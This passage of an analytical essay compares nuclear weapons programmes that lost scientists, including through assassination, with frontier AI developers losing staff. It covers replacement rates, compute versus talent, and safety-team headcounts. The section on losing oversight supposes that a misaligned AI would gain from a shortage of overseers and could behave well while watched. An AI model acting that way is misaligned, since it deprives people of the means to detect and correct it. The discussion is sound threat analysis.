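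Both explanations are probably right. Losing the experts made the job harder than it looked, and the managers failed to allow for that. Even experienced staff might not have solved the whole problem. Engineers eventually found that the old process had relied on an impurity that modern cleaning methods removed, and the original workers do not seem to have known that the impurity mattered.

Fogbank is still the best of these cases for judging what happens when nearly all the experts in one process leave. The agency recovered, and it considers the new material at least as good as the old. Relearning the process took longer than the one-year delay, because the original schedule already included some time for it.

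### What comparative research finds

*Nuclear scientists as assassination targets* (2012), by William Tobey, a former official at the same US agency, is the standard article on attacks against nuclear scientists. It concluded that killings might delay a weapons programme but would not halt it. His updated version, *Overview* (2020), explains that such programmes involve hundreds of key people. Tobey reasons that a country with enough scientists to attempt a bomb will have enough to carry on after losing several. He thinks the US Army could very likely have replaced even the general in charge of the Manhattan Project.

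This argument rests on a handful of cases and applies to the loss of a few people, so it doesn't settle what would happen if a programme lost half its designers.

Jordan and Whitlark collected many more cases, nearly 100 between 1944 and 2025, in which at least four countries targeted scientists from nine national programmes. They count capturing, threatening and injuring scientists as targeting, as well as killing them, so the Allied race to capture German scientists is included. They conclude that removing experts may delay a programme but is unlikely to destroy it, and could make a government want nuclear weapons more.

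In an earlier talk at the Notre Dame International Security Center, Whitlark counted 48 killings and asked why there had been so few if the method worked. Governments may doubt that it works, but they may also fear retaliation or have few opportunities. The rarity of killings is therefore only weak evidence that the method fails.

Jordan's Georgia Tech CV lists the full study as work in progress. The published summary does not give an average delay or compare programmes that lost scientists with similar ones that did not.

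### Why the effect of losing people is hard to isolate

Such a comparison would be difficult even with complete data. Scientists working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran have been the most frequent targets since 1950, and none of those countries has built a nuclear weapon. Targeting may have contributed to that, but Iraq also faced an air raid on its reactor, a war, sanctions and international inspections. Iran has faced sanctions, sabotage and bombing, and its leaders apparently decided to halt work on a warhead in 2003.

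The order of events rarely shows how much the loss of a scientist delayed a weapons programme. The head of Iraq's nuclear programme was murdered in June 1980, and Israel bombed the country's reactor a year later. His death may have delayed the programme by years or not at all. Nobody can know which without seeing how the programme would have gone if Iraq had lost the reactor but kept him.

Governments also choose which programmes to attack, which biases the comparison in two directions. They are most likely to attack programmes that are advancing quickly, which makes killings look less effective than they are. But they usually apply other kinds of pressure to the same programmes, which makes killings look more effective than they are. It is hard to say which bias is larger. Attempts to learn from departures at AI developers have the same problem.

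A loss can also have an effect that does not show up in the overall timetable. Building a bomb requires enriched uranium and a working weapon to put it in. If a country works on both at once, the total time is roughly

T = max(U, W)

where U is the time needed for the uranium and W is the time needed for everything else. Suppose U is ten months and W is five. The country will have a bomb in ten months. If the loss of its designers raises W to eight months, it will still have one in ten, and the loss will appear to have made no difference. But if the country then finds a way to finish the uranium in three months, it will need eight months instead of five, and the missing designers will suddenly account for a delay of three.

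The numbers are invented, but Iran may be in a similar position. American analysts think that its timetable depends heavily on its remaining stock of enriched uranium, so their estimate could stay the same whether the killings damaged weapons design badly or hardly at all.

### The case that killings delay or deter

Supporters of the killings argue that even a temporary delay is worth having. Tobey, who is sceptical of the method, accepts that a government may regard any delay as a victory if diplomacy has failed. It might use the time to negotiate, or the hostile government might fall.

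The institute's argument for lasting damage is that secret programmes restrict information, so perhaps only a few people knew the latest work and how all the parts should fit together. Israel also destroyed a copy of Iran's archive of weapons documents, and Albright and his colleagues think that knowledge can be lost if the people who hold it die and the records disappear at the same time. This is consistent with the tacit-knowledge argument described above and with what happened to Fogbank. But the institute's argument depends on Iran having no other copies and having trained no successors, and neither is easy to check.

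Killings may also frighten people who survive. Israel warned a much larger group of Iranian scientists in 2025 that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. According to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Israel Aims To Make Iran’s Nuclear Program a*, Iran's leaders had taken comfort in believing that their many experts would make any military strike a temporary setback.

Egypt provides some evidence of deterrence. In the early 1960s it employed German rocket specialists, and in 1962 Israeli agents killed a German businessman who was helping to supply its missile programme. According to Tobey, others involved reportedly received threats. Most of the Germans had left by the mid-1960s, but fear was not their only reason to go, since West Germany had also put pressure on them and offered some of them better jobs at home.

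### The case that killings backfire or miss the knowledge

In *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, Agahi (2026) argues that killing scientists does not erase what they already taught other people. Ten of the 11 scientists on the Israeli list had university positions, and several had supervised many students. When Iran's leaders scaled down the warhead effort in 2003, they discussed how to document past work and keep skilled staff, according to records that Israel later took from Tehran. The institute describes how universities then became a place to train and recruit people for secret work.

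Attackers may also misjudge who matters. During the Second World War, American officials considered kidnapping or killing the German physicist Werner Heisenberg because they thought he might be building a bomb. They knew him unusually well because several Manhattan Project scientists had studied with him, but they overestimated his role. One of them later acknowledged that not much was happening in the German programme by 1944. Tobey points out that past achievements are a poor guide to whose skills a programme will need next, and that engineers or technicians may matter more than famous scientists.

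The political harm from killing scientists can outweigh the benefit of the technical delay. Jordan and Whitlark warn that a government can present dead scientists as martyrs and gain support for its nuclear programme. Hecker and Milani (CISAC), two Stanford scholars who called for an end to the killings, noted that Iran's own government had also intimidated and imprisoned nuclear scientists. Foreign attacks may make it easier for that government to claim to be protecting them.

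Agahi's main example of a hardened response is the law Iran's parliament passed after Fakhrizadeh's death. It required the government to enrich uranium to 20%, use more advanced centrifuges and restrict inspections if Iran did not get sanctions relief. But the United States had abandoned the nuclear agreement in 2018, and Iran had been breaking its limits since 2019. The killing may have made the law pass sooner or with more votes, but it is much less certain that Iran would have kept to the lower limits if Fakhrizadeh had lived.

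Secrecy is a more practical drawback. Tobey predicted that killings would give governments a reason to hide the names of their scientists from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. Iran now denies the agency access to its most sensitive sites, and inspectors cannot confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The bombing is probably the main reason for the loss of access, since inspectors first left because the attacks had made their work unsafe. Whatever the cause, foreign governments now have less information to judge whether the killings worked.

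Agahi prefers the approach that the United States took to Soviet weapons scientists after the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States helped pay for civilian research, partly through an international centre established in 1992, so that the scientists could earn a living without working for another country's weapons programme. The results are also hard to measure, because nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have gone abroad.

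## Could frontier AI development survive the loss of its experts?

Frontier AI development would very probably survive the loss of any one team, because several others could continue the work. A single developer is more vulnerable. One that hires as fast as Anthropic could replace a tenth of its staff in under six weeks, but after losing half it might need a year or more to recover its skills. There is less reason to be confident about expertise in overseeing AI systems, because far fewer people have it and existing models would keep running without them.

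### Frontier AI and weapons programmes compared

| | Frontier AI | Nuclear weapons programmes |
|---|---|---|
| People with core skills | Probably 5,000 to 15,000 worldwide | About 40 to 3,000 design staff in each |
| Independent teams | At least 12 organisations by mid-2025 | Usually one or two in each country |
| Places | Mostly the United States and China | Usually one or two main design sites |
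| Published knowledge | Many methods and some complete models | Basic physics, but few engineering details |
| Growth | Anthropic's staff doubled about every 8.4 months | Often rapid at first, then slow or negative |
| Physical bottleneck | Advanced chips | Enriched uranium or plutonium |

The table compares the whole AI field with individual weapons programmes, which makes AI look sturdier than any one developer is. DeepSeek had 150 researchers and engineers at the end of 2024, the same as the number of people doing weapons work in South Africa in 1989. Anthropic's training staff, about 1,330 by the middle estimate, is a little larger than Britain's weapons staff was in 1952. A developer that lost its experts might therefore be in much the same position as a weapons laboratory that lost its own, except that rival companies would still be doing the same work.

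Some of those rivals exist because experts left other developers. According to Contrary Research, Anthropic's future chief executive left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed. OpenAI still went on to train GPT-4, and Anthropic became another frontier developer. Nuclear weapons designers could hardly have left to start a rival program, because their governments controlled both the secrets and the uranium.

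Losing experts could stop the whole field only if they were few, concentrated in a few places and impossible to replace in time. They are few only if we count just the people trusted to lead a very large training run, of whom there may be several hundred. They are concentrated by country, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace finds that the United States and China are extending their lead in top AI talent. But a law or disaster in one of those countries would leave the other's developers working, and no developer has more than about a fifth of the workforce. Whether a developer could replace its experts in time depends mainly on how many it lost.

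### How quickly a developer could replace its staff

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees to 5,300 in 21 months. If a company doubles in size every D months and loses a share x of its staff, the time it needs to regain its old headcount is

t = D × log₂(1 / (1 − x))

With D at 8.4 months and x at 10%, t is about 1.3 months, or five and a half weeks. If the company loses half its staff, it needs 8.4 months to return to its previous size. Anthropic's technical departments grew almost as fast as the whole company, so their recovery times would be nearly the same. Even after recovering, the company would remain behind its original growth path, by about five and a half weeks in the first case and 8.4 months in the second.

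The arithmetic is the same whether people leave for a rival, emigrate, lose their visas or die, but the assumption that hiring continues at the old pace is more reasonable in some cases than in others. A company that loses staff over pay can raise pay. A ban on foreign researchers would shrink the pool of recruits as well as the team, and violence might make people afraid to join. After a large loss, a company would also have fewer people to interview candidates.

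Experience returns more slowly than headcount. In an invented example, a team of 1,000 experienced people loses 100 and quickly hires 100 newcomers. Each newcomer at first does half as much as an experienced person and takes up a tenth of a colleague's time. The team is back to 1,000 people but does the work of 900 + 50 − 10 = 940 experienced ones. If it lost 500 people and could somehow hire 500 newcomers at once, it would do the work of 500 + 250 − 50 = 700. The second result is probably too optimistic, because some skills would have disappeared and each remaining expert would have a newcomer to teach.

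Anthropic's chief executive justified the 2024 hiring slowdown by saying that "talent density beats talent mass", according to Contrary Research. Hiring mostly senior people, as the company now does, also leaves its experts with less teaching to do. It doesn't help the field as a whole, though, because replacing an expert by hiring one from a competitor only moves the vacancy to the competitor.

The field can add experienced people only by giving more researchers time on real projects, such as large training runs, and this can take years. AI researchers seem to learn faster than weapons designers did, partly because an AI team can test an idea on a small model within days, whereas a designer might have waited years for a nuclear test. AI agents can also take over some routine work while newcomers learn, though they can't yet replace the people who decide what to try.

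### Whether talent or computing power limits progress

Losing some researchers should cause little delay if chips are the main limit on progress, but it could cause a lot if skilled people are. The argument for chips starts with developers' spending on them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure and $3.152 billion on personnel, according to EconoTimes, so computing cost 2.8 times as much as people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which equals more than 120 years of personnel spending at the first-half rate.

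Both half-year totals cover more than research. The computing bill includes the cost of answering customers' requests, and the personnel bill includes salespeople. Much of the pay is also in shares. EconoTimes reports that headcount growth added $1.9 billion to share-based pay and $510 million to cash pay compared with the first half of 2025, so Anthropic could not have spent most of that increase on chips instead.

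Kwa's rule of thumb is that the pace of research depends on labour and computing, each raised to a power. These powers can be estimated from this spending, because if a company divides its budget well, each input's power equals its share of the budget. Labour made up 26% of Anthropic's spending on the two, which implies that losing 10% of its researchers would slow progress by about 3%. Kwa's own power for labour, 0.55, puts the slowdown at about 6%. The higher figure is probably closer for research, because much of the computing bill comes from serving customers, which lowers labour's share. Both estimates are based on researchers being interchangeable, so they can't be used to predict what would happen if a company lost everyone who understood one part of the system.

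The argument that talent matters rests largely on how much companies pay for it. Anthropic's personnel costs for the half-year come to nearly $1 million per employee if its average headcount was about 3,250, as steady growth would imply. Companies would have little reason to pay that much, let alone the $100 million signing bonuses Meta reportedly offered, if enough chips could make up for mediocre researchers.

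But expensive chips also help explain the pay. Anthropic's computing cost about $49 million a day, so a $100 million bonus equals about two days of it. A researcher who got the same results with 1% less computing would save the company about $90 million in six months. When Meta recruited top researchers in 2025, it promised them "industry-leading levels of compute" as well as enormous pay, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The researchers evidently wanted chips too, because having more of them made their skills more valuable.

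Chips are much more concentrated than researchers. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI. Depending on how the remaining 18% is divided, the Herfindahl index is between 0.53 and 0.56, equivalent to just under two countries with equal shares. For NeurIPS authors it was about 0.29. The United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China but has somewhat fewer NeurIPS authors, and it produced about 1.7 times as many notable models in 2025. That lead should have been much larger if only chips mattered, while China should have been ahead if only the number of researchers did. This is only rough evidence that both matter, because model counts are a poor measure of quality and Chinese developers can copy published American methods.

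Within a few years, computing power may limit AI development more than the supply of researchers does. According to tentative estimates in Epoch AI's article, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their use was growing faster than the total. If their share starts at 20% and rises by a third each year, it will reach about 80% within five years. After that, they could expand only about as fast as manufacturers made new chips. Researchers could still make progress by finding ways to do more with the same computing power. Good ideas would become more valuable, but a developer might have little use for thousands of extra people to test them.

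Chips also stay behind when people leave. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so if either lost its research staff, the owners could rent the chips to someone else. This would be easier than transferring a weapons programme's uranium. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent part of its computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

### Halting, slowing and losing oversight

#### Halting development everywhere

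To halt frontier AI by removing experts, someone would have to disable teams at a dozen or more organisations in several countries at about the same time, then prevent replacements from starting again with published methods and open-weight models. Nearly 26,000 people had papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference alone. Most of them could not run a large training project today, but many could learn. None of the weapons programmes described above clearly stopped because it lost a few experts, and most had far fewer potential replacements.

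A war or disaster that removed most of the world's AI researchers might halt development for years, but it would also wreck much else that training depends on, including chip supply and electricity. An enforceable international agreement would be a more plausible way to stop development. It would limit what researchers and companies may do without removing anyone, so the experts would still be available to check that others were complying.

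#### Slowing one developer

Slowing one developer is much easier than slowing the whole field, and competitors already try to do so by hiring its staff. A company delayed by a few months could lose its lead, and one delayed by a year could end up trying to sell a model worse than a free one.

The effect on overall AI progress would be much smaller. People who leave one company usually take their skills to another, and customers and investors may follow them. Slowing the leading developer in the hope of making AI safer might put a less careful company in front. The killings of weapons scientists also encouraged secrecy, and AI developers that felt threatened might publish less and admit fewer outside inspectors.

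#### Losing the people who can oversee AI

A misaligned AI might gain most from a shortage of people able to oversee it. A hostile government or an accident could cause the same shortage even if no one intended to help an AI.

Organisations working on AI safety had only about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 worked in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. A more recent count, published in March 2026 in Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, covers only four developers. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives Olson's figures as about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%, with teams ranging from two or three people to about 200.

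The 2025 total included only about 85 technical safety staff at those four developers. Replacing the 85 with Olson's 373 brings the total to about 1,400, of whom about 900 do technical work. That is less than a tenth of the middle estimate for the frontier training workforce. The comparison is rough because developers define safety work differently, and someone who studies how a model can deceive its users may also help to train it.

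These counts miss many people who could help, including several Chinese groups and most academics who do safety research outside dedicated organisations. Of 954 papers on frontier AI safety in 2026, only 150 involved a dedicated safety organisation or funder. People who train models also have many of the skills needed to investigate them, so the reserve is probably thousands of people.

New people are arriving quickly too. Between 2,000 and 2,500 were expected to complete technical safety fellowships in 2026, more than the whole field employed a year earlier. But employers are short of senior researchers to supervise them. If the field lost staff, it could quickly replace them in number but still lack people whom a government or company would trust in an emergency.

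Time matters more here than it does for training. A developer that takes six months to rebuild a team loses six months of progress, whereas people responding to a dangerous model might need the right experts within days. They also could not rely freely on AI to replace those experts. An AI agent that helps write training code can be useful even if nobody fully trusts it, because people can test the code. But its analysis is poor evidence about whether it or a closely related model is deceiving people.

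Existing models would keep running if their developers' research staff disappeared. Once training is over, a model's parameters are stored in files, and software loads them onto chips to answer requests. The operators need electricity, working hardware and someone to maintain the system, but they don't need to know how the model was trained. Cloud companies already run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI has no operational control over the computing power they use to run its models.

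Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without its developer. Epoch AI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in an isolated environment without internet access. Working without human input, the model built attacks that compromised six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The experiment shows that a model can do skilled and potentially harmful work without its developer's involvement. It doesn't show that a model could keep itself running against people's wishes, since Epoch's researchers supplied the computers and could switch them off.

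A misaligned AI could gain only so much from the loss of experts, because technicians can shut down a data centre without understanding machine learning, and the model would still depend on people to supply power and repair equipment. But somebody has to recognise that a shutdown is necessary, and a model that behaves well under observation may give operators no reason to act. Operators would also need to know where other copies were running. Losing safety researchers would therefore weaken people's ability to detect and understand a problem more than their physical ability to turn off a machine they already distrusted.

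### What preserves knowledge

Good records would help with all of these losses. Poor records made Fogbank harder to remake, but an AI developer should be able to keep much better ones, because it can automatically store its code, data recipes, training measurements and intermediate models. The hardest thing to record is why people made their choices. Notes on failed experiments and on the warning signs that led engineers to intervene would probably help a replacement team more than another description of the final settings.

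People need practice to work from written records. A developer can have two or more people learn each important task, rotate them between projects and ask a team to restart an old training run without help from those who built it. The team would then find missing instructions while the original staff were still there to supply them. This exercise takes time and uses chips, so a company in a close race will be tempted to put it off.

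Sharing methods protects the field even if one organisation loses everything. It also helps competitors and could help people misuse a model, so developers have reasons to keep some training methods secret. The case for sharing is stronger for methods that test whether a model is deceptive or keep it contained, because other developers' models could cause harm too. But some details might help a model or its users evade the tests, so developers may prefer to share those only with trusted evaluators.

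Spreading teams across organisations and countries gives the best protection against a single law, war or disaster. Teams that do oversight also need to be independent of the developers. Government institutes, universities and non-profit evaluators can preserve expertise if a company collapses, but they can use it on closed models only if they have access. Agreeing in advance who may inspect a model, and who may order its operators to shut it down, would save time if the people who normally made those decisions were gone.
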